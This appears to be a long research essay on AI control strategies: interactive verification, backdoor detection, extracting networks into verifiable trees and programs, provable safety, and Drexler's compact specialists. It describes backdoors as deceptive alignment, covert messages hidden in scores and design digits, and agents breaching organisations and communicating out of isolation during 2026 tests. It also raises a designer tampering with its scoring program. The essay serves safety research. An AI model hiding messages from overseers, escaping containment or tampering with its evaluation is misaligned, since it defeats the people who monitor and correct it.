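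If f equals g and the AI was honest throughout, the person may flag at most 1% of inputs. If f gives the wrong answer to x\*, the person must flag x\*. Westover proves that the person can win with probability above 98% when n is large enough, provided n² bits are enough to describe any function in the class and computing its answers does not take too long. The commenter frisby pointed out that n² could be replaced by any fixed power of n, so the theorem covers a very broad range of functions.

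#### How the proof works

The person picks n³ random inputs and asks for g's answers. Let B be the set of functions in the class that match all of them. A function that is wrong on at least 1/n of all inputs will match with a probability of at most

`(1 − 1/n)^(n³) ≈ e^(−n²)`

and the class contains only 2^(n²) functions, so it is very unlikely that any function this bad gets into B. For example, if n is 100, the functions are 10,000 bits long and the person checks a million inputs. A function that is wrong on 1% of inputs matches every answer with a probability of about e^(−10,050). There are about e^(6,930) functions in total, so the chance that even one bad function gets through is around e^(−3,120).

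The functions in B could now vote on the answer to any new input, but there are far too many of them to list. The person therefore needs the AI's help in two ways:

- Before deployment, the AI states how many functions B contains and proves it interactively. The person asks random follow-up questions, and a false total forces the AI into more false claims until it makes one that the person can check directly. A theorem in complexity theory guarantees that such proofs exist for any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.
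- For each new input, the AI has to prove that more than 99% of the functions in B give the same answer as f. If it fails, or if the person has ever caught it cheating, the person flags the input.

The second proof uses the Goldwasser–Sipser protocol. Suppose B contains 1,000 functions. The person sorts them into 100 buckets by a random rule and names one bucket. If nearly all the functions agree with f, the bucket should contain about ten that do, and the AI can produce one for the person to check. If fewer than ten functions in B agree with f, the bucket probably contains none of them. Repeating the test makes a mistake less likely.

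Because x\* is random, at least 99% of the functions in B will very probably give the right answer to it. If f gives the wrong answer, at most 1% of B can agree with f, so the AI cannot prove that most of them do.

#### Limits of the theorem

Westover lists several problems that would have to be solved before the method could help with alignment. The person still needs the untrusted AI's help every time they use the model, although frisby noted that one message from the AI per input would be enough. The AI also has to do extremely hard computations. In the example above, it would have to count matches among 2^10,000 functions, which no physical computer could do by brute force. An honest AI that couldn't produce the proofs would have all its inputs flagged.

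The random choice of x\* is probably the most serious limitation. Someone hiding a harmful behaviour in a real model would choose the trigger deliberately, perhaps a date or a particular phrase. The functions in B can still be wrong on a small share of inputs, and a hostile AI would choose its trigger from among those if it could. Westover also wants to allow for several bad inputs, which he thinks may be easy.

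The game also draws inputs uniformly from all strings of bits. Far less than 1% of these are meaningful sentences, so a procedure could flag every meaningful sentence and still stay within the limit. A useful version for language models would need guarantees about the inputs people actually send.

Finally, the proof needs many answers from g. To keep flags below 1%, it has to exclude functions that are wrong on one input in 10,000, which takes about 7,000 answers for each bit of description length. If the descriptions are 10 million bits long, the person needs about 70 billion answers. If they are 16 billion bits long, the length of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the person needs about 110 trillion. Shorter descriptions therefore greatly reduce the number of answers needed, but still leave too many for a human to supply.

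The theorem requires g, the behaviour people want, to have a short description. Westover accepts that a full account of human values may be very complicated, but thinks that "act acceptably", which includes not killing everyone, might have a fairly simple description. Much of the theorem's relevance depends on whether he is right. The theorem also fits a model that imitates a trusted process better than it fits Drexler's compact learner, which has no target function to match.

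### Detecting backdoors without the AI's help

Westover adapted his game from research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. In the paper's game, an attacker first chooses a function, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small fraction, ε, of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

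The defender judges one input at a time because some backdoors can't feasibly be detected by examining the model without a suspicious input. Earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser and others showed that an attacker can use cryptography to insert such a backdoor. The trigger must also be random, because attackers who could choose it themselves could make the original and altered functions look equally normal.

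A defender with unlimited computing power can use distillation to check whether a suspicious input triggers a backdoor in a suspect function. The defender trains many new functions, each on a small, independent batch of the suspect function's answers, and rejects the input if most of them disagree with the suspect function on it. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000. A batch of 2,000 answers has less than a 20% chance of including a changed one, so most of the new functions learn only the normal behaviour.

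The defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With a VC dimension of 20, the defender in this example succeeds at least about 97% of the time. In general, the defence becomes reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If L bits are enough to describe any function in the class, the VC dimension is at most L. Shorter models therefore allow guarantees against backdoors that affect a larger share of inputs.

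A defender with realistic computing power does much worse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can obfuscate an ordinary-sized circuit (rewrite it to hide how it works without changing what it does) so that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Westover's theorem covers circuits of the same kind. Since ARC's impossibility proof also uses uniformly random triggers, the difference between the two results seems to come mainly from the powerful AI's help.

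#### Why decision trees are easier to defend

A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to an input, such as whether the fourth bit is a 1, and each result determines which branch to follow until a leaf gives the output. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can protect moderately sized trees just by checking how deep the input's leaf is.

Suppose the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in a trillion (about 2⁴⁰). A trigger reaches one leaf in each tree, and those two leaves give different answers for every input that reaches both. If both leaves were less than 20 questions deep, this would change more than one answer in 2⁴⁰, so at least one must be 20 or more deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. A defender who rejects every input that reaches such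 a leaf will therefore catch almost every trigger and raise very few false alarms.

ARC calls this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer, without having to learn a replacement. It does not extend easily to other forms. In one of ARC's examples, a logical formula gives a wrong answer to a single input, although every part of the formula receives only common patterns of 0s and 1s on that input. Rewriting the formula would expose the rare pattern, but a defender would need to know how.

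ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a system cooperates only while it believes it is in training. The analogy is imperfect because a deceptive system need not use a random trigger. Retraining on its answers may also fail, since a similar training process produced the deception. But developers who trained a system have its training data and earlier versions, which might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model. They would lose much of this advantage if an untrusted AI wrote the model.

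### Converting a network into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) is an early demonstration of learning a skill with a neural network and then moving it into a checkable form. Its method, VIPER, turns game-playing networks into decision trees. The tree plays the game, the network acts as the teacher by giving the best move in each position the tree reaches, and an ordinary algorithm builds a new tree from all the examples so far. This resembles on-policy distillation because the student learns from situations it gets into itself.

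VIPER also uses the teacher's estimate of how serious each mistake would be. In the video game Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way hardly matters while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is close. VIPER weights each example by how bad the worst possible move would be, so training concentrates on positions where a mistake is serious. To play Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves), while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967.

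| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score | Property verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 out of 21 | How much each of five positions can change before the tree changes its move | Under 3 seconds per position |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 out of 250 | The paddle never misses the ball, after a repair | Under 5 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a cart moving right | 3 | 200 out of 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
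| Balancing a pole in place | 3 | 200 out of 200 | The pole returns to upright after small disturbances | 3.9 seconds |

For comparison, a leading tool for verifying neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the five Atari positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

In simplified Pong, verification found a fault that testing had missed. The tree had a perfect average score over 50 games, but the verification software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding one question to the tree, and the software then proved that no losing positions remained. The original network didn't lose from that position, so the conversion had introduced the fault, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the network lost from other positions.

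These proofs are narrow. The one for simplified Pong assumes a ball that bounces without friction, starts in the upper half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed. The balancing proofs use simplified physics. For the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no exact description of how the game responds to each move, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. The Atari tree also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, whereas its teacher worked from images. For a harder task, making a simulated two-legged animal run, VIPER's tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, and the researchers did not verify that tree.

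A decision tree that software can check may still be too large for people to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for producing trees so deep that people can't follow their decisions by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees were not the best available for their size. Using a tree as the student should still help prevent it from inheriting the teacher's traits unnoticed, since a tree does not share the teacher's starting weights.

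### Converting a network into a program

A program can store intermediate results and repeat steps, so it can express many skills much more briefly than a decision tree. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that automatically converts small networks into Python programs. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry some numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS has four main stages:

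1. It searches for the smallest network that does a task with 100% accuracy on test examples.
2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that keeps the same behaviour.
3. It looks for clusters in the hidden states and tries to interpret each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's steps, and puts them into a Python loop.

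In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, one for the next digit of the answer and one for the carry, as in addition on paper. The network had learned this method without being given it. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, to verify that the resulting program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. They wrote the proof partly by hand and hope later systems will automate this work.

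MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30, with three attempts per task to write a program from one pair of example lists. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison favored MIPS, because it could train its networks on many examples and the researchers had dropped every task that the networks couldn't learn.

MIPS was fragile. It solved addition in base 2 but not in base 3, and found the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. Sometimes it failed because the hidden states were too noisy to sort into whole numbers. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used continuous quantities that MIPS could not represent. Its largest network had a hidden state of only 81 numbers, and all the tasks used lists of 10 or 20 items. Michaud and colleagues call MIPS a "modest first attempt"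 and list transformers and much larger networks as future work. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program synthesis to attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input.

### Requiring the AI to supply the proof

The ambitious version of this work is Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal that AI systems turn what they learn into software with a machine-checkable proof. They argue mainly that a proof can be trustworthy even if the system that wrote it is not. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but a small, reliable program can check each step with little computation, and no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the formal specification, with AI assistance, and leave the rest to AI systems, which could write the software directly or convert a neural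 network into it.

They expect that the finished systems generally won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. They also want hardware that won't run any program without a suitable proof. In their example of a terrorist trying to make a virus, the AI that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the machines that make DNA and the drones that would spread the virus would all require proofs of safety before acting.

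Some of this had precedents by 2023. Engineers had built seL4, a small operating-system core, and proved properties of it, though this took enormous effort. AI was also getting better at finding proofs. OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of the theorems in a formal mathematics collection in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that this trend would make verified software much cheaper.

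#### Whether large systems can become provable code

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates the proposal, collects doubts about provably safe AI. One is that proving anything important about an extremely complex system is probably impossible. This is too strong as a general claim, because programmers can design a complex system so that each part comes with its own proof, as they did with seL4. The objection applies better to extracting code from an existing network, because nobody designed the network to be provable.

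The extraction experiments involved much simpler tasks than those a capable AI system would perform. Adding binary numbers has a short exact algorithm, but translating a novel may not. Much of a translator's skill is knowledge of particular facts that can't be derived from general rules, so a program with the same skill might contain billions of bits of data that would be as unreadable to people as a network's weights. The program's specification would also have to define a good translation.

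One way around this is to prove something weaker. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an opaque AI could supply a proof that each action it recommends stays within set limits. A machine translator's developers might not be able to prove that its translations are good, but they could prove that the surrounding software never opens a network connection. This kind of proof scales much better because no one has to understand the translator.

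#### Whether anyone can specify harm

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to express formally, so they would start with requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody accesses a computer without valid credentials. Meeting such requirements would protect powerful AI systems from theft and important infrastructure from attack, even if nobody formalised human welfare.

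Requirements about the physical world are harder to prove, because the proof has to use a mathematical model of the world. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes. Ordinary errors in the model seem a more immediate problem. Bastani and colleagues had to specify exactly how a ball moves before they could prove that a paddle never misses it. Proving that a new molecule is safe for humans would require a similarly reliable model of the human body, and a hostile designer could look for harms that the model leaves out.

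A proof that a compact learner's software stops after a set time and can read only the files its developers provide would remain valid whatever the model learned. But proving that it never gives dangerous advice would require covering everything anyone might later teach it.

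## Teaching and combining compact learners

A compact learner can do very little when the designing AI delivers it. Developers must then give it general lessons, train copies as specialists and combine the specialists into a useful system. Each lesson restores some of the knowledge compression removed, so from this point safety depends on what developers teach and what each specialist retains.

### From empty learner to fixed specialist

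After intelligence distillation, Drexler's 2015 procedure continues in five steps:

1. Developers expand the learner with generic lessons in how to learn. Drexler does not list them, but mathematics and programming exercises would be natural choices because they contain few facts about the world.
2. They make several copies and teach each one a single specialty from an audited curriculum.
3. They can distil each specialist again, which narrows it to its own tasks and removes its ability to learn.
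4. They start every task from the same saved state.
5. They connect the specialists through interfaces that carry only task descriptions and results, in a form such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

In knowledge metering, developers start with a learner that knows almost nothing and record every lesson they give it. They can then estimate what a specialist knows without understanding the numbers inside it. They couldn't do this with a present-day language model, which starts with an unknown amount of knowledge. The method's weak point is that the records don't show what a specialist has inferred from its lessons. Drexler suggests that a specialist in hypersonic aircraft could do without language, politics and geophysics. But an aircraft designer has to know how air density changes with height, which is already some knowledge of the planet.

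The second distillation can use the same operator as the first, with different inputs:

`Improve(initial-AI, specialist, metric(specialist's tasks, min-MDL)) → fixed specialist`

The main change is that candidates for the fixed specialist are tested without getting lessons first. Candidates for the compact learner do get lessons, so storing facts only makes them longer. The specialist has to store the facts its job requires, but it doesn't need the machinery for learning, which would add unnecessary length. A circuit designer, for example, would keep the rules of circuit design and lose the ability to learn Portuguese.

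The specialist will probably keep some ability to learn. A system that tries 1,000 shapes for a wing has to use the results of the first 999, so it must learn within a task even if it retains nothing afterwards. The size limit also gives less protection the second time, because the specialist now legitimately needs many facts and a hidden plan could draw on them. The designing AI also gets another chance to add something.

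Restarting a system from a saved state is ordinary good engineering, since it makes behaviour consistent and lets developers reproduce faults. In 2019 Drexler added that it makes collusion harder. Copies without memory make one-off decisions, so they can't reward or punish one another for earlier behaviour.

### One request through an engineering-design system

The appendix to the 2015 report applies these steps to engineering. Suppose an engineer needs a heat sink, a piece of metal that carries heat away from a computer chip.

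1. The engineer describes the problem and sketches the space available. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" asks about anything missing, then produces an annotated diagram and a table of requirements.
2. A specification generator turns these into a formal physical description. The chip gives off 100 watts, the air is at 35°C and the chip must stay below 85°C, so its temperature may rise by at most 0.5°C per watt. If the requirements conflict, a separate explainer translates the problem back for the bot to discuss with the engineer.
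3. Design generators propose candidates, starting from a catalogue of past designs where they can.
4. Design evaluators test each candidate with the help of a simulation server. A candidate that allows a rise of 0.62°C per watt leaves the chip at 97°C and fails. One that allows 0.45°C keeps it at 80°C and passes.
5. The generators and evaluators repeat their work until they have a good design.
6. A curator adds the design to the catalogue if it is new and performs well.
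7. The explainer and the bot present the result to the engineer.

Drexler describes what most of the parts do. What each can do without follows mainly from what it receives:

| Part | What it needs to know | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch bot | The engineer's language and preferences, and the terms and diagrams of the field | How to design a heat sink |
| Specification generator and explainer | The bot's diagrams and tables, and a formal language for physical requirements | Ordinary conversation |
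| Design generators | Shapes, materials and past designs | Human language, and who wants the design |
| Evaluators and simulation server | The relevant physics and the scoring rules | Human language, and the purpose of the design |
| Curator | How to compare and index designs | The conversation behind each design |

Only the bot talks to people, therefore, and it can't do the engineering, so it would be hard for a design generator to persuade or deceive the engineer in words. But the design still reaches the outside world. A design for a heat sink that cracks after a year would pass through even a very narrow interface, and the evaluators would catch the flaw only if they simulated a year of use.

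### Whether learning ability can exist without knowledge

All of this assumes that a strong learner can start with very few facts. Drexler's main example is the infant. He argues that because infants can become professors, general mechanisms and weak expectations are enough for open-ended learning.

Infants may start with more than he allows. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the "core knowledge" school of psychology, which holds that infants have basic cognitive systems before they learn language. The paper adds that many cognitive scientists think language later reorganises thought completely. If they are right, adult reasoning depends on the kind of contingent knowledge that a compact learner lacks. An infant also needs about 30 years of experience to become a professor, and nobody could audit all of it.

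The human genome is a better argument for a small learner. It has about three billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits per letter, which is less than half the size of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that the genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, so evolution must have produced an algorithm for learning. His guest Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since joined Anthropic, agreed that the genome encodes learning algorithms, but pointed out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, so genomes evidently store some finished skills as well.

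Source code can be much shorter. A training program of 10,000 lines, with 40 characters per line, takes up 3.2 million bits. But it produces a capable language model only after processing a lot of text, which Patel puts at 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words per minute, one person would need about 375,000 working years to read it. A curriculum of 10 million tokens would take about three months.

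The main difficulty in applying Drexler's argument to current technology is that it requires a learner that is small and also learns quickly from little material. If the compact learner is the training program, it is tiny, but its curriculum is too large and broad for people to audit. If it is the trained model, it can learn a specialty from a short curriculum, but it already contains a great deal of knowledge about the world.

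#### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy thinks something like this may be possible. In the interview, he says that training on internet text gives a model knowledge and, as an unrelated effect, builds internal circuits for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much and cope badly with anything unlike the internet. He wants researchers to remove some of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

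Andrej Karpathy describes a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" in a post reproduced in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*. Web Directions' interview summary, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, gives his guess for the size of the core as about a billion parameters. He aims for a better model rather than a safer one, but the result would resemble a compact learner.

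Karpathy had also explained why such a model is hard to build. In a July 2024 comment that the developer Simon Willison quotes, he says that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. In his view, developers therefore need large models to rewrite the data in a better form before they can make models smaller. Drexler's procedure also starts with a capable AI and then produces a compact one.

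The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that reasoning can be separated so cleanly from knowledge. People learn to reason from concrete examples, so removing the examples might remove the skill too. He also cites Anthropic research that found a small model had a pattern of activity for "dog", while a larger one had further patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs those broader ideas, it may need a large model.

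#### Evidence from small models

Recent small models partly support Karpathy. In *Models Are Getting Dumber on Purpose*, the developer Walter van der Giessen (2026) collects results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The 9-billion-parameter version scored about twice as high on a general intelligence index as the next best model under 10 billion parameters. On a test of factual knowledge, however, the 4-billion and 9-billion versions usually lacked the answer, and in 80 to 82% of those cases they made one up. These results fit the view that reasoning compresses better than facts.

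But these models contain little knowledge only in comparison with larger ones. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a 9-billion-parameter model can store 18 billion bits of knowledge, which is more than they estimate English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. Developers also use larger models to train many small ones, so a small model's reasoning may depend on broad knowledge that the larger model needed.

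Experiments that restrict training data are more direct evidence, but they remove very little of it. The strictest filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments removed about 8% of documents, and the models did no worse in unrelated subjects. This shows that developers can leave out one dangerous subject, but a compact learner would have to do without nearly every subject.

Researchers also find it hard to measure reasoning separately from knowledge. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares a model's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning, and attributes the immediate answers to stored knowledge. If accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, for example, the 15-point gain would be attributed to reasoning. But the answers after reasoning also draw on knowledge, so the comparison can't show how well the model would reason without it.

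By 2019 Drexler relied less on keeping models ignorant. In discussing translation, he expected developers to let specialists' training overlap wherever that improved their work. Someone translating a history of chemistry, for example, needs to know both subjects. This overlap makes specialists more useful but weakens knowledge metering as a safeguard.

### How safe parts can form an unsafe whole

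A system of specialists may be unsafe even if each specialist is safe. Drexler accepts this. His examples of systems that specialists can form include engineering teams and market economies, which are vastly more capable than any of their members.

Suppose a company connects its engineering system to specialists in market forecasting, contracts and purchasing, then tells the whole system to increase profits. No single part could run a company, but together they might. Something also has to split the work into smaller tasks for them, which Drexler calls a specialty in its own right. The specialist that does this would probably need the most information about the system's purpose, so developers would have good reason to watch it most closely or to leave that job to people.

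In 2019 Drexler warned that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. A collection of services may tend to gain resources even if no part of it has that goal, much as an economy grows without having a will. He recommends studying such systems both as engineering designs and as possible agents. He thinks it is especially hard to deal with people who deliberately build adaptive agents for open-ended goals such as making money.

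Narrow interfaces reduce hidden communication but don't eliminate it. An evaluator that gives each design one of 1,024 scores can send ten bits per design. Over 1,000 designs, it could send 10,000 bits, twice the earlier estimate for a two-page plan. The part receiving the scores would have to know the code. The evaluator would also have to give some designs the wrong score, so checking scores with a second evaluator would make this much harder.

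The problem is worse in the 2015 procedure because all the specialists are copies of one compact learner, so they could share a flaw or a hidden code. Drexler asks which safety measures fail independently and which have a common cause of failure. If three measures each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together in 1 of 1,000 cases when the failures are independent, but in 1 of 10 when the same flaw defeats them all. Using several compact learners from different designers would reduce this risk and would also suit the competition between diverse systems that Drexler proposed in 2019.

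### What a stream of tasks reveals

A specialist can learn about the world from its tasks as well as its training. For example, it could infer the size of human hands from requests for tools and the voltage of the electricity supply from requests for appliances. Drexler acknowledges that tasks can carry significant information about apparently unrelated matters, and his main remedy is to restart the specialist.

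Suppose each request reveals 50 bits about people and their surroundings. A system that remembered everything would have 4 million bits after 80,000 requests, which matches the earlier low estimate of the background knowledge a plan might need. If the system restarted for each request, it would never have more than 50. Restarting protects best when tasks are small, because a large request, such as redesigning a city's transport network, might reveal millions of bits at once.

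Forgetting everything is wasteful, so Drexler also offers a more relaxed policy that lets the system keep the products of its work, such as theorems, circuits and mechanical designs, in a compact standard form. The engineering system's catalogue does this, so later design generators can benefit from past work without access to the conversations that led to it.

The catalogue could still carry hidden messages from one task to the next. If each design has ten measurements, each with three more decimal digits than a factory needs, the extra digits could hold about 100 bits per design, or about a million bits across ten thousand designs. Drexler recommends storing designs in the shortest general form, partly because this reduces the information they contain. Rounding every measurement to the precision the factory can use would remove most of this capacity for hidden messages.

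### Systems that remember

Restarting adds little burden for developers at present, because language models already do it. Karpathy says in the interview that a model with an empty prompt always begins from the same state, and that it has no equivalent of sleep, when people seem to turn the day's events into lasting memories. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives a technical reason, catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before.

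Many AI developers see this as a defect and want to fix it. According to Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram describe putting a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights and giving everyone a model that is always training. Such a model would have no fixed state to return to unless its developers saved one. It would also learn from daily work that nobody had audited in advance.

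Memory is easier to control when it is stored as text, because developers can read and delete a page far more easily than they can remove a fact from a model's weights. In April 2026 Karpathy published a method for having a model build and maintain a "wiki", a set of linked pages that summarise what it has read. R&D World's *Is Karpathy's viral LLM wiki helpful?* describes one with about 760 pages. Its owner requires a source for every factual sentence, makes the model propose changes instead of writing files directly, and keeps a record of automated edits. This setup is close to Drexler's curator and catalogue, although the wiki covers companies and people as well as technical subjects.

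Text memory also makes it easier for AI systems to share information. La Nación's *Del Rubik al cerebro ampliado con la IA* (2026) reports that Google based an open standard on Karpathy's method so that different AI agents can share knowledge bases. This is useful for ordinary work, but letting every specialist read the same wiki would defeat the purpose of separate curricula.

Drexler's own advice to pool the experience of many copies also weakens the restart rule. Pooling is attractive because 1,000 copies gather experience 1,000 times as fast as one. Each copy could still restart after every task, but the next version would learn from all their tasks. Developers would therefore have to audit the pooled experience as carefully as the original lessons.

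Adding separate modules might let developers improve a system without changing the original model. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos (2026) had AI agents write small modules, such as a calculator and a mistake detector, and attach them to a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 41% to 55%, and its own weights stayed the same. Developers could remove such a module to restore the original model exactly. They would still have to check each module, because an AI wrote it.

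## Deciding whether the strategy is worth using

Drexler's own writing partly explains why intelligence distillation has stayed outside mainstream AI development. He designed it for a situation that had not yet arrived. In 2019 he reserved it for a near-worst case, and even then offered it "not as a prescription". He thought that developers who applied the same principles from the start would avoid that case. The other likely reasons are inferred from the method's requirements and drawbacks.

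In 2015 Drexler hoped developers would find his advice acceptable, because separating a learner from its knowledge was already normal research practice. The practice also had ordinary benefits, such as making experiments easier to repeat by training an empty learner on a known dataset, and allowing the same learner to serve many applications. He listed the cost, delay and uncertainty of safeguards as subjects for research, but gave no estimates. Developers now start most projects with a general model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Starting with an empty learner would mean giving up that head start, which suggests that following the advice would require a much bigger change now than in 2015.

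### The designer has to exist first

Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that building a limited AI might first require another AI that is dangerous. Intelligence distillation requires one by design, because the AI that writes the compact learner must be able to build AI systems better than itself. Developers therefore take on the risk of creating that AI before they get any benefit.

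The capable system still exists after distillation, so someone could steal it, or the company could keep using it because it does more than the smaller model. Distillation therefore reduces the danger only if the smaller model does work that the capable system would otherwise have done.

Drexler expects the skills needed to improve AI to arrive before the broader skills needed to seize control. He also expects highly capable systems to follow weaker ones, so developers should have experience training and using the earlier versions. If a project's AI became able to design a compact learner in month 20 and became a dangerous agent in month 26, for example, developers would have six months to use it fairly safely. They would have no such period if the order were reversed.

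For that case, Drexler proposes going back to an early, harmless version and developing it again with different training data, simulated environments and objectives. Going back is easy because developers already save earlier versions. Drexler thinks the redevelopment would need only fairly abstract problems, because improving a learning algorithm takes little detailed knowledge of what it will later learn.

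Developers would find it much harder to be sure that the second attempt would turn out differently. Today's AI systems learned to do AI research largely from human writing and code. If that material is essential, the second attempt may never produce a capable designer without it, but including it may produce the same dangerous agent. Developers would also have to pay for the new training while their competitors continued their work.

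#### The order of events in 2026

Events in 2026 allow a rough test of Drexler's assumption. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. AI systems were doing a substantial share of AI research, but had not begun the rapid, open-ended improvement that starts Drexler's scenario.

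AI systems had already shown some dangerous skills. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

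These incidents don't refute the assumption in its strict form. Drexler meant that recursive improvement would come before agents with world-changing goals and a workable plan to take control. METR concluded that the July agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, which is a much smaller aim.

But the incidents weaken his practical conclusion that developers could apply his controls before any AI worked against them. An AI that attacks another company to learn about its own score would be a poor designer. Intelligence distillation also gives the designer a score, and the designer might find tampering with the scoring program easier than shortening the learner. Developers who want a trustworthy designer may need to choose and preserve one well before recursive improvement arrives, while it is still unclear which version they will need.

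### Whether limited systems can compete

Much of the debate about competition uses a distinction between tools and agents that Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2011. A tool works out which action would best achieve a result and shows its answer to a person, while an agent also takes the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else. Drexler's specialists would be tools too, since they deliver designs and other answers for people to use.

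#### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern expects agents to displace tools, partly because people are slow. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

`1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)`

This formula is called Amdahl's law. Gwern applies it to a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. However good the program becomes, the process can run at most twice as fast as it does now.

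| Share of the time that people take | Speedup if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. The company may even prefer an agent that is much faster or cheaper but worse in other ways.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves every answer from a superhuman tool might eventually add as little as those players did.

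Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are making their systems more agent-like because it makes business sense and users want it.

The speed argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. A trading firm can lose money in a fraction of a second. But if a factory needs three weeks to make a new heat sink, an engineer's one-hour review of the design adds only about 0.2% to the total time.

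#### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern's second argument, which is more troublesome for a compact learner, is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful, because a system learns better if it can choose what to study, how long to think and which outside resources to use. An agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should perform at least as well as a tool if it can learn when to act. But this comparison ignores any harm the agent does.

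Drexler's restrictions would remove some of these choices but not others. Gwern sorts them by how far they reach from the inner workings of a network, and each has a different effect on the limits around a compact learner:

| What the system chooses | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|
| Which part of its input to examine, and how long to compute | Little, because no new information comes in |
| Which examples in a fixed dataset to learn from | Little, if developers have audited the whole dataset |
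| The design of its own network | Developers have to check the new design |
| Which websites, databases or programs to consult | Developers no longer control what it knows, unless they restrict access |
| Which experiments to carry out in the world | It gains unaudited knowledge and affects the world directly |

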